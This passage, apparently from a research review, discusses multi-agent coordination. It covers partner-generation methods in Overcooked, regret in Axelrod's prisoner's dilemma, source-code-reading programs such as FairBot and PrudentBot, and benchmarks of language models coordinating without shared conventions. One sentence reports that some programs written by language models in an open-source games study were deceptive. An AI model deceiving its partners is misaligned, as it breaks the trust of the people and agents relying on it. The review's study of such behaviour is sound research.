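In Overcooked the gains were smaller. In the hardest kitchen, state blocking scored 246 in self-play and 168 in cross-play, so some private conventions remained. Without the blocked partners, the cross-play score dropped to 38. Kang and colleagues also reran Jha and colleagues' cross-environment training in that kitchen and got 52 in cross-play, even after 100 times as many training steps. The comparison may be unfair, because state blocking trains in the test kitchen, while cross-environment training is meant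 for kitchens the agent hasn't seen. State blocking also had the highest scores in a study with 40 people.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on partners from the same training process as the agent. Their generator relies on the assumption that a new partner does the same task competently and differs mainly in which states it avoids. This assumption fits a game about dividing up goals very well, but it fits a signalling game less well because two partners can visit the same states and still mean different things by the same signal.

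### What a designer can do

All of these methods still need an assumption about partners, but the assumption is now built into the program that generates the training partners, where it is easy to overlook. A designer should therefore write down the partner class before training, in terms that someone else could check. A buyer would learn more from that description than from the number of training partners. For a delivery robot, the class might be partners who can finish the job with at least one teammate, recover from a mistake within five rounds, and don't change their habits during a shift.

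The tests should then include partners from outside that class. Changing the random seed is a start, and it exposed a large loss in Villin and colleagues' kitchens, but the same method generated both pools of partners. A stronger test would add partners from other generators, scripted partners, people, and, for each stated assumption, at least one partner that breaks it. Reports should list results separately for each kind of partner. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one competing method came close to ROTATE's average in two kitchens mainly because it did well with partners trained by ordinary self-play, and the average hid its weaker results with the others.

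The agent's opening moves deserve particular care, since they come before it knows anything about the partner. A good opening reveals the partner's convention and can be undone. Suppose an agent will meet a walker on 100 mornings and doesn't know which side the walker always takes. It can guess a side on the first morning, or step aside for the usual 0.6 and watch where the walker goes. Some walkers never forgive a collision, and after one the agent can earn only by stepping aside. The average scores are:

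| Walker | Agent guesses first | Agent steps aside first |
|---|---|---|
| Forgives collisions | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Never forgives a collision | 79.7 | 99.6 |

If stepping aside scored zero, opening with it would lower the score by half a point with a forgiving walker and raise it by 49 points with an unforgiving one. Passing on an unfamiliar signal in Ni and colleagues' game serves the same purpose. But their Overcooked agent commits to a random specialist at the start, which is harmless only if the partner and the kitchen allow recovery from a wrong guess.

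A cautious opening works only if the partner shows its convention while the agent waits. If both agents wait, they learn nothing about each other, so each should sometimes go first, at random. A partner might also take hesitation as a refusal to cooperate, and in a single short meeting there may be no time to watch before acting.

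## How much a policy loses by not being best against every partner

Even if every policy falls short with some partner, a designer may not mind if the shortfall is small. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a good game for measuring this shortfall because tit-for-tat, a simple policy, is known for doing well with many kinds of partner.

### A small loss with two partners

Axelrod (1984) proves in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that no policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every partner if the future matters enough. In his main example, each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each round counts for a fraction w of the round before, because the players may never meet again or may care less about later payoffs. With w = 0.9, earning 1 point in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81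 + ... = 10 points.

The proof needs only two partners. One always defects, and the best response is to always defect too. The other plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. Always cooperating with this second partner earns 3/(1 − w), while always defecting earns 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperating is better when w is above one half. In that case, no policy is best with both partners, because the agent would have to open with defection against the first and cooperation with the second.

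Other partners lead to the same conclusion at lower values of w. One such partner opens with defection, then cooperates forever if the agent cooperated in the first round and defects forever otherwise. Against this partner, the agent does best to cooperate once and then always defect if w is above one fifth. If w is one fifth or less, the players are unlikely enough to meet again that always defecting is a best response to every possible partner, so the game does have a best policy. Cooperating loses the agent at least 1 point immediately and can raise its later payoffs by at most 4 points per round, which at these values of w are worth at most 1 point in total.

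With w = 0.9, the payoffs with Axelrod's two partners are:

| Partner | Best response earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Constant defection earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Retaliates permanently | 30 | 30 | 14 |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 point with the constant defector, because it cooperates in the first round, and nothing with the retaliator. Randomising lowers the largest regret only slightly. An agent that plays always-defect with probability 1/17 and tit-for-tat otherwise has a largest regret of 0.94, the lowest possible with these two partners. Tit-for-tat's loss with the defector stays at 1 point however long the game is likely to last. With w = 0.99, it earns 99 of a possible 100 points.

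### A partner that rewards an opening defection

Now add a perverse partner. It opens with cooperation, then cooperates forever if the agent's first move was defection, and otherwise defects forever. Tit-for-tat earns 3 points in the first round and 0 in the second, when it copies the partner's opening cooperation. From the third round on, both players defect. The total is

3 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.1

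Constant defection earns 5 points every round, for a total of 50. Tit-for-tat therefore has a regret of 38.9 with this partner, compared with at most 1 with the other two. Nearly all of that loss comes from the first move, since an agent that opens with cooperation can earn at most 12 points here, whatever it does next.

The agent can't tell the perverse partner from the retaliator in the first round, because both open with cooperation. By the time they behave differently, the agent has already made the choice that matters. With all three partners possible, the agent does best by opening with defection about 71% of the time, and its largest regret is then 11.3 instead of 0.94. Tit-for-tat lost little in the earlier comparison only because the perverse partner wasn't included.

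### A large loss with an ordinary partner

Even a plausible partner can cause a large loss. In Axelrod's tournament, 14 programs submitted by game theorists and one that chose at random played one another in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per game, compared with 600 for mutual cooperation throughout. Another entry, JOSS, played tit-for-tat except that it defected 10% of the time after the agent had cooperated. Tit-for-tat averaged only 225 points in five games with JOSS, while an agent that always cooperated would have scored about 540 per game.

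Each player answered the other's last defection with one of its own, so a single random defection by JOSS started a series of alternating defections. When JOSS defected at random again during the series, both players defected for the rest of the game. With w = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns about 24.4 points on average against JOSS, while constant cooperation earns 27.3. The loss is much smaller because later rounds, where most of the damage happens, count for little. Tit-for-tat loses more against JOSS as the game gets longer, while its one-point loss against a constant defector becomes trivial.

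Tit-for-tat was not the best policy for that group of entrants either. Axelrod found that a program that defects only after two defections in a row would have averaged 532 points, and a revised version of another entry would have averaged 542. Tit-for-tat won again in his second tournament, which had 62 entries, but the more forgiving program did not finish in the top third because some of the new entries exploited its tolerance of single defections. Axelrod concluded that the best level of forgiveness depends on the other players.

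### Programs that read each other's code

In all these cases, the agent has to act before it knows its partner's policy. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead study two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can each read the other's source code before choosing.

The simplest cooperative program in this setting cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It is fragile because adding a comment to one copy may be enough to make the two defect against each other, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Barasz and colleagues therefore examine FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No partner can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system never proves anything false.

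It is less obvious that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got the answer wrong when he first asked them what would happen. The copies cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, then the system can also prove the claim itself. FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, so that claim would be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, a proof exists, and both copies find it.

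A real program can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch shows that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as both limits are large enough, and that the two programs can be written differently.

The outcome also depends on what a program does by default when it finds no proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. When this program meets a copy of itself, Löb's theorem applies to the claim that the program defects. With a large enough proof limit, both copies prove this claim and defect, even though the program seems more trusting than FairBot. With a limit of only ten characters, the program can't prove that a constant defector will defect, so it cooperates and earns nothing.

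FairBot cooperates with a partner that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' other main program, PrudentBot, avoids this loss. It cooperates only if it can prove that the partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a partner that always defects. The second proof needs the extra assumption that the axioms used in the first are consistent.

With Axelrod's payoffs, these programs earn the following amounts in a single meeting:

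| Partner | Best response earns | Constant defector earns | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant cooperator | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| TrollBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot has no regret with any of the first four partners. TrollBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with a constant defector. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot would, so TrollBot defects against both.

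### Why no program is best with all others

Barasz and colleagues prove that no program is best with every partner, even when it can read the partner's code. For any program X, there is a partner that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X earns at most 1 point with this partner, while any other program earns 3 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. X therefore has a regret of at least 4.

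The argument is valid however X behaves, because this partner responds to the text of X's code and not to what the code does. No improvement in X's decisions can therefore prevent the loss, though adding a comment to the code would be enough to make the partner cooperate.

The same kind of problem arises even if we admit only partners that judge a program by its behaviour. Barasz and colleagues define such a class, the modal agents, which includes FairBot, PrudentBot and TrollBot. A modal agent's choices depend only on what it can prove about how a partner acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. If two modal agents ever behave differently towards a third, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. A partner can therefore still punish any difference in behaviour, as TrollBot does.

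Some partners are also willing to cooperate but need a longer chain of reasoning to decide to. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of such partners, which are slower versions of FairBot. They state, with only a sketch of the proof, that every modal agent that defects against a constant defector fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest members of the family.

These examples don't show that independently designed cooperative programs will fail together. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tests this for four designs:

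- FairBot.
- A variant that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the partner's.
- A version of PrudentBot that allows for partners who randomise.
- A program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its partner's program to see how the partner would treat it, then copies the result. The random element prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

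Oesterheld proves that any two of these programs cooperate with each other if θ is no higher than 1 − ε. Here θ is the minimum probability with which his PrudentBot requires a partner to defect against a constant defector, and 1 − ε is the probability that the fourth program does so. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects against the fourth program. With Axelrod's payoffs, PrudentBot then earns 1.2 points on average and its partner earns 0.95. Each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. The program that cooperates only with exact copies does not cooperate with any of the four designs.

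All of this assumes that each program sees the code its partner will actually run. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange artificial, and say the proofs may take too long to find in practice. A partner can also be deceptive even when its code is visible. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs for games of this kind, and some of the programs were cooperative while others were deceptive.

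### What determines the size of the loss

The causes of these losses are easier to separate in the repeated matching game. Suppose the partner always plays the same one of N actions, each equally likely, so there are N possible conventions. With w = 0.9, an agent that knows the convention earns 10 points. The table gives the best policy's average regret in three cases. In the first, the agent sees the partner's action after each round. In the second, it learns only whether the actions matched, so it has to try actions one at a time. In the third, the partner never matches the agent again after one mistake.

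| Possible conventions | Agent sees partner's action | Agent sees only success or failure | First mistake is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9.0 | 9.9 |

If the agent can see the partner's action and recover from a mistake, the loss stays below 1 point however many conventions there are. If it can't see the partner's action, the loss grows with the number of conventions, though a longer game helps. With w = 0.99 and 100 conventions, trying actions one at a time loses about 37% of the possible score, down from 90% in a shorter game. If the first mistake is final, the agent still loses 99%, because it can't use the extra rounds to recover.

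In Axelrod's tournament, a program called DOWNING lost many points through an early mistake, even though recovery was possible in principle. It estimated how its partner responded to each action and then chose what seemed best in the long run. But it began by assuming that its partner wouldn't respond to it at all, so it defected in the first two rounds, and many of the other programs punished it. It finished tenth. With a more optimistic initial assumption, the same program would have averaged 542 points and won. The original averaged at most 401, so the assumption lowered its score by at least 141 points per game.

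Identifying a partner helps only if the agent can do it before it has to commit. A constant defector reveals itself in the first round, and tit-for-tat can still adjust, losing 1 point. The perverse partner doesn't reveal itself until the second round, when it is too late to adjust. FairBot avoids the one-point loss against a constant defector because it can examine its partner before it acts.

But reading the partner's code doesn't determine which convention to use. The prisoner's dilemma has only one way for both players to cooperate, which helps explain why Oesterheld's four designs cooperate with one another. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself introduces a separate convention for every way of writing the code. The lever game has nine equally good choices, and two programs that read each other's code still have to choose the same one. Barasz and colleagues leave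 such games as an open problem, writing that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn the interaction into a coordination or bargaining problem without solving it.

Perverse partners add little to the average loss when they are rare. Suppose 1% of partners are perverse in the way described earlier and the rest are permanent retaliators. Tit-for-tat then has an average regret of 0.39 points, although its largest regret is still 38.9. It earns more on average than constant defection until about 29% of partners are perverse. A designer can therefore ignore a few perverse partners when aiming for a good average result, but not when aiming for a guarantee with every partner.

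Calculating this loss requires some estimate of who the partners are. Constant defection averages 30 points across all possible partners, weighted equally, and tit-for-tat only 21.75. But in Axelrod's first tournament, the eight programs that did not defect first took the top eight places. Barasz and colleagues, who study programs that read code, also judge which partners are likely. They don't expect a program like TrollBot to arise naturally, and they regard PrudentBot as good enough for the modal agents one might actually meet, though they acknowledge that they have no formal argument for this.

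## Whether actual partners resemble those in the proofs

The proof about a single meeting requires only partners with conflicting conventions, while the proof about learning requires partners who adapt in ways that defeat the agent's search. Experiments with game-playing programs and language models provide a good deal of evidence about conflicting conventions, but very little about partners who adapt.

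### Telling a clash of conventions from a lack of skill

A low joint score does not show that two players had incompatible conventions, because incompetent players also score badly. The theorems concern partners with whom some other policy would have done well. The cat-and-dog game shows the difference. In the version that Hayler and colleagues use, showing the animal costs 5 points, a guess gains or loses 10, and the second player can end the game for half a point. Suppose the second player takes a lit bulb to mean a dog and a dark one to mean a cat:

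| First player's policy | Best response earns | This second player earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on for a cat, off for a dog | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Light on whatever the animal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pays to show the animal | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A first player who lights the bulb for a cat is competent, and so is the second player, but they need different partners. A first player who always turns the light on conveys nothing, so no partner could earn more than half a point with it.

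A useful test therefore needs at least two scores, one with a partner that suits the agent and one with other partners. If the first is high and the second is low, conventions probably clash. A solo score also helps when one player could do the whole task alone. Even if conventions do clash, the agent may be at fault for missing one that was easy to see.

### From Hanabi to purpose-built test partners

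Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, paired Hanabi agents trained by different methods. One method was off-belief learning, which trains an agent to read earlier moves as if a random player had made them, so that the moves carry no private meaning. Agents trained this way did well with each other but poorly with agents trained by ordinary self-play. Lack of skill was probably not the cause, since self-play agents usually score close to the maximum of 25 with the partners they trained with.

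The agents then practised with their new partners, and Nekoei and colleagues measured their adaptation regret, the total gap between the best response's score and the agent's score during practice. All the leading methods needed millions of samples of play to adapt well. In most cases, off-belief agents adapted no faster than agents from independent Q-learning, an older method that treats the other player as part of the environment. Nekoei and colleagues point out that nothing in the original training taught the agents to adapt quickly. They also doubt that one algorithm can play Hanabi well with any expert partner without practice.

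That doubt is consistent with the no-free-lunch results, but the experiment shows only that existing methods fail with some existing partners. It also suggests a more ordinary obstacle than the partners in the learning proof. The agents could adapt, but only after more games than any person would play with them.

The results of such tests depend heavily on who the test partners are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, object that researchers often generate test partners by the same method as training partners, which makes the two groups too similar. They build test partners for Overcooked and a football game in four steps:

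1. Choose a reward that adds a few bonuses or penalties for particular events to the game's own score. Keeping the game's score in the reward discourages sabotage.
2. Train a partner on this reward, together with an approximate best response that receives only the game's score.
3. Select the partners whose best responses differ most from each other.
4. Add earlier versions of the selected partners, which earn about half as much with their best responses.

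For the third step, they count how often each event occurs in a best response's play. To compare two best responses, they multiply the counts for each event and add the products. If two best responses each handle three onions and one plate, every comparison gives 10, including each response with itself, and the measure of variety (a determinant) is 10 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 0. If the second handles one onion and three plates instead, comparing it with the first gives 6, and the measure rises to 10 × 10 − 6 × 6 = 64. Comparing the partners' own behaviour would work less well, because partners who behave differently may have the same best response.

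They also score the agent relative to the best response to its partner. An agent that earns 40 of a possible 50 points with a beginner has coordinated better than one that earns 100 of a possible 200 with an expert. This keeps a partner's lack of skill from counting against the agent. The results in Overcooked were consistent with tests on people. The existing training methods produced too few varied expert partners.

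Partners of this kind can follow conflicting conventions, but in the formal model they act only on the current state of the game. They cannot retaliate for an earlier action or wait for a long run of one action unless the state records those actions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a later Hanabi benchmark (2025), has the same limit. It uses programs that stand in for human players, and their behaviour stays fixed during testing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add that such stand-ins may not fully reproduce what people do.

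In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues criticise the field for measuring only task performance and ignoring how the two players work together. If one player does nearly all the work, a high score is little evidence of whether the agent can handle its partner's conventions.

### Language models that must coordinate in silence

Hayler and colleagues ran their main tests on nine small games, with two kinds of agent. A text agent asks a language model for each move. A code agent has the model write a program for both players before the game starts. The code agents make the two causes of failure easier to separate, because each program contains a pair of policies meant for each other. The table gives average scores for programs written by five developers' models, namely Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek's V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast:

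| Game | Both policies from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different developers' models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten-round signalling | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal conventions | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best convention | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Brittle bridge | −184.61 | −86.34 | −146.85 | none |

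In the cat-and-dog game, nearly every program worked with its own partner policy, so most of the losses with other partners came from clashing conventions. Some programs listed cat before dog and on before off, so they used a lit bulb for a cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and used a dark bulb. Alphabetical rules can also depend on the language of the instructions, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

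In the bridge game, by contrast, lack of skill accounts for much of the poor average, and the theorems don't address skill. Two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, which brings a 1,000-point penalty. Many programs failed even with their own partner policy. DeepSeek's averaged −598, while GPT-5.2's averaged about −13, a loss of roughly one point for each turn needed to cross.

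Similar scores can have opposite causes. As a text agent playing with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 in the cat-and-dog game, close to the −0.51 for code agents from different developers. But as the first player, it consistently turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so it had no convention that could clash with a partner's.

Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures to a poor grasp of the game, not noticing that no shared convention exists, and weak reasoning about how a partner will read a signal. They say their experiments can't separate these causes. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that either meaning of the light was arbitrary, then chose "cat" rather than give up 5 points. GPT-5.2 wrote in its own reasoning that the opposite meaning was natural.

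More recent models have not clearly solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the animal in only 6% to 11% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 did so in 0% of trials at its lowest reasoning setting and 74% at its highest. Gemini 3 Pro consistently signalled a cat with the light, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, paid to show the animal in all 20 of its games as first player. A new version of a partner can therefore follow a different convention, which may make what an agent learned about the old version useless.

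The scores for two programs by the same model come from only three pairs per model, and the average of 2.41 in the cat-and-dog game has a standard error of 2.40. I trust the direction of the gaps more than their size.

### When the partners can talk

In the matching game, the players can communicate only through their actions. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), language models can talk freely while they solve a maze on a 6 × 6 grid. Each player gets a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. Both players must agree on each move. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the players stop *b* steps from the goal, they score (a − b)/a. Stopping two steps short on an eight-step route earns 0.75.

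Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone before pairing each with a copy of itself. About half solved nearly every maze alone when they saw the full map. Giving one model both partial maps lowered the score significantly for about a third of them, while working with a copy lowered it for almost all. Lack of skill at mazes therefore can't explain the whole loss.

Different training can't explain it either, since copies of a model have the same training. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column, while the other read them as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which mean the same in both systems, so neither player noticed the mismatch at first. Their conventions did clash, but one question would have resolved it. When partners can talk, failing to ask is a lack of skill, and the theorems about silent play don't make it unavoidable.

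Davidson and colleagues trace many of the failures to this lack of shared reference points. OpenAI's o3 typically did better because its first message set out a coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols on its map but not how it would describe positions. Together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to imitate the weaker model's style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two copies of a weaker model that then finished the maze on their own, though bringing o3 in later helped less.

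Pairings across developers also gave some evidence of incompatibility. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Flash-Lite gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, yet did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After adjusting for the models' strength, the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. But two models from other developers scored slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4 than with their own copies, although the difference was within the margin of error. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today.

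### Whether shared training data aligns conventions

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, much of it by people, so their conventions should be more alike than those of partners drawn at random from all possible policies. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measure this likeness with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If six out of ten players choose one answer and four choose another, the index is

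(6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9) ≈ 0.47

A high index is good news for a designer who knows the population. Let p(j) be the share of players who choose answer j. Two players drawn independently from these shares match with probability

Σ p(j)² ≤ max over j of p(j)

because the left-hand side is an average of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves. An agent that always gives the most popular answer therefore matches at least as often as members of the population match each other. In the example, it matches 60% of the time. In a single round, a population that coordinates well with itself cannot shut out an outsider who knows its favourite answer, whereas a secret handshake in repeated play can.

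Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, often by using cultural associations. Models from the same family agreed substantially more than a mixed group did.

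More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list, a convention that is useless when the partner sees a different order. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised agreement to the human level or above on both sets of questions. The models apparently shared relevant knowledge but did not use it by default.

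Following alphabetical order helped programs coordinate in one version of Tiny Hanabi, a small signalling game, and hurt them in the other. In the first version, two conventions are equally good. Programs from different developers nearly always chose the alphabetical one, playing A for card 1 and C for card 2, and averaged 9.53. A method that ignores names, such as other-play, would have to take the safe option, worth 8. In the second version, only the reverse mapping earns the full 10 points. Some programs still followed the alphabet, and the average across developers fell to 6.48, below the safe option.

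Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one lever pays slightly more than the rest and a different lever has a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a similar split between developers in its title, and its tests include a game about choosing the option that stands out.

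The theorems don't establish how common bad partners are, so none of this contradicts them. Shared training data is a strong reason to reject the uniform average over partners as a description of language models, but a much weaker reason to expect one policy to work with all of them, because how much they agree varies with the game, the model family and the wording.

### Partners who are learning too

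Most of these tests either keep the partner's behaviour fixed or start over after one short game. The maze players had at most 50 turns. Hayler and colleagues' ten-round signalling game comes closest to long interaction, because the players can build a convention from earlier rounds. When text agents played it with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, well above the 50 that the safe option guarantees. But the text agents did not play this game with other developers' models, and Hayler and colleagues leave adaptation across repeated games to future work.

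The tests therefore cannot show whether two agents that keep learning for months would forgive early mistakes, or how quickly. They also cannot show whether real delays in adapting ever resemble those of the partner who rewards only persistence. Hayler and colleagues mention a real deadlock in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through. Such caution works well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead, but two identical cautious policies can block each other. A random delay could have solved this problem, so the deadlock is not evidence of a partner who outlasts every search.

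If the partner is a program, an experimenter could test its forgiveness by copying it, along with its memory, mid-game. One copy would meet a series of mistakes and the other would not. Each would then play for a long time with an agent that repeats the same action. If their average scores approach the same level, the mistakes were repairable over that period, as they are with an open-ended partner. Repeating the test after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds would show whether recovery takes longer as the shared history grows, as it does with fictitious play. Nobody can copy a person, so a study of human partners would have to randomly assign people to meet early mistakes or not.
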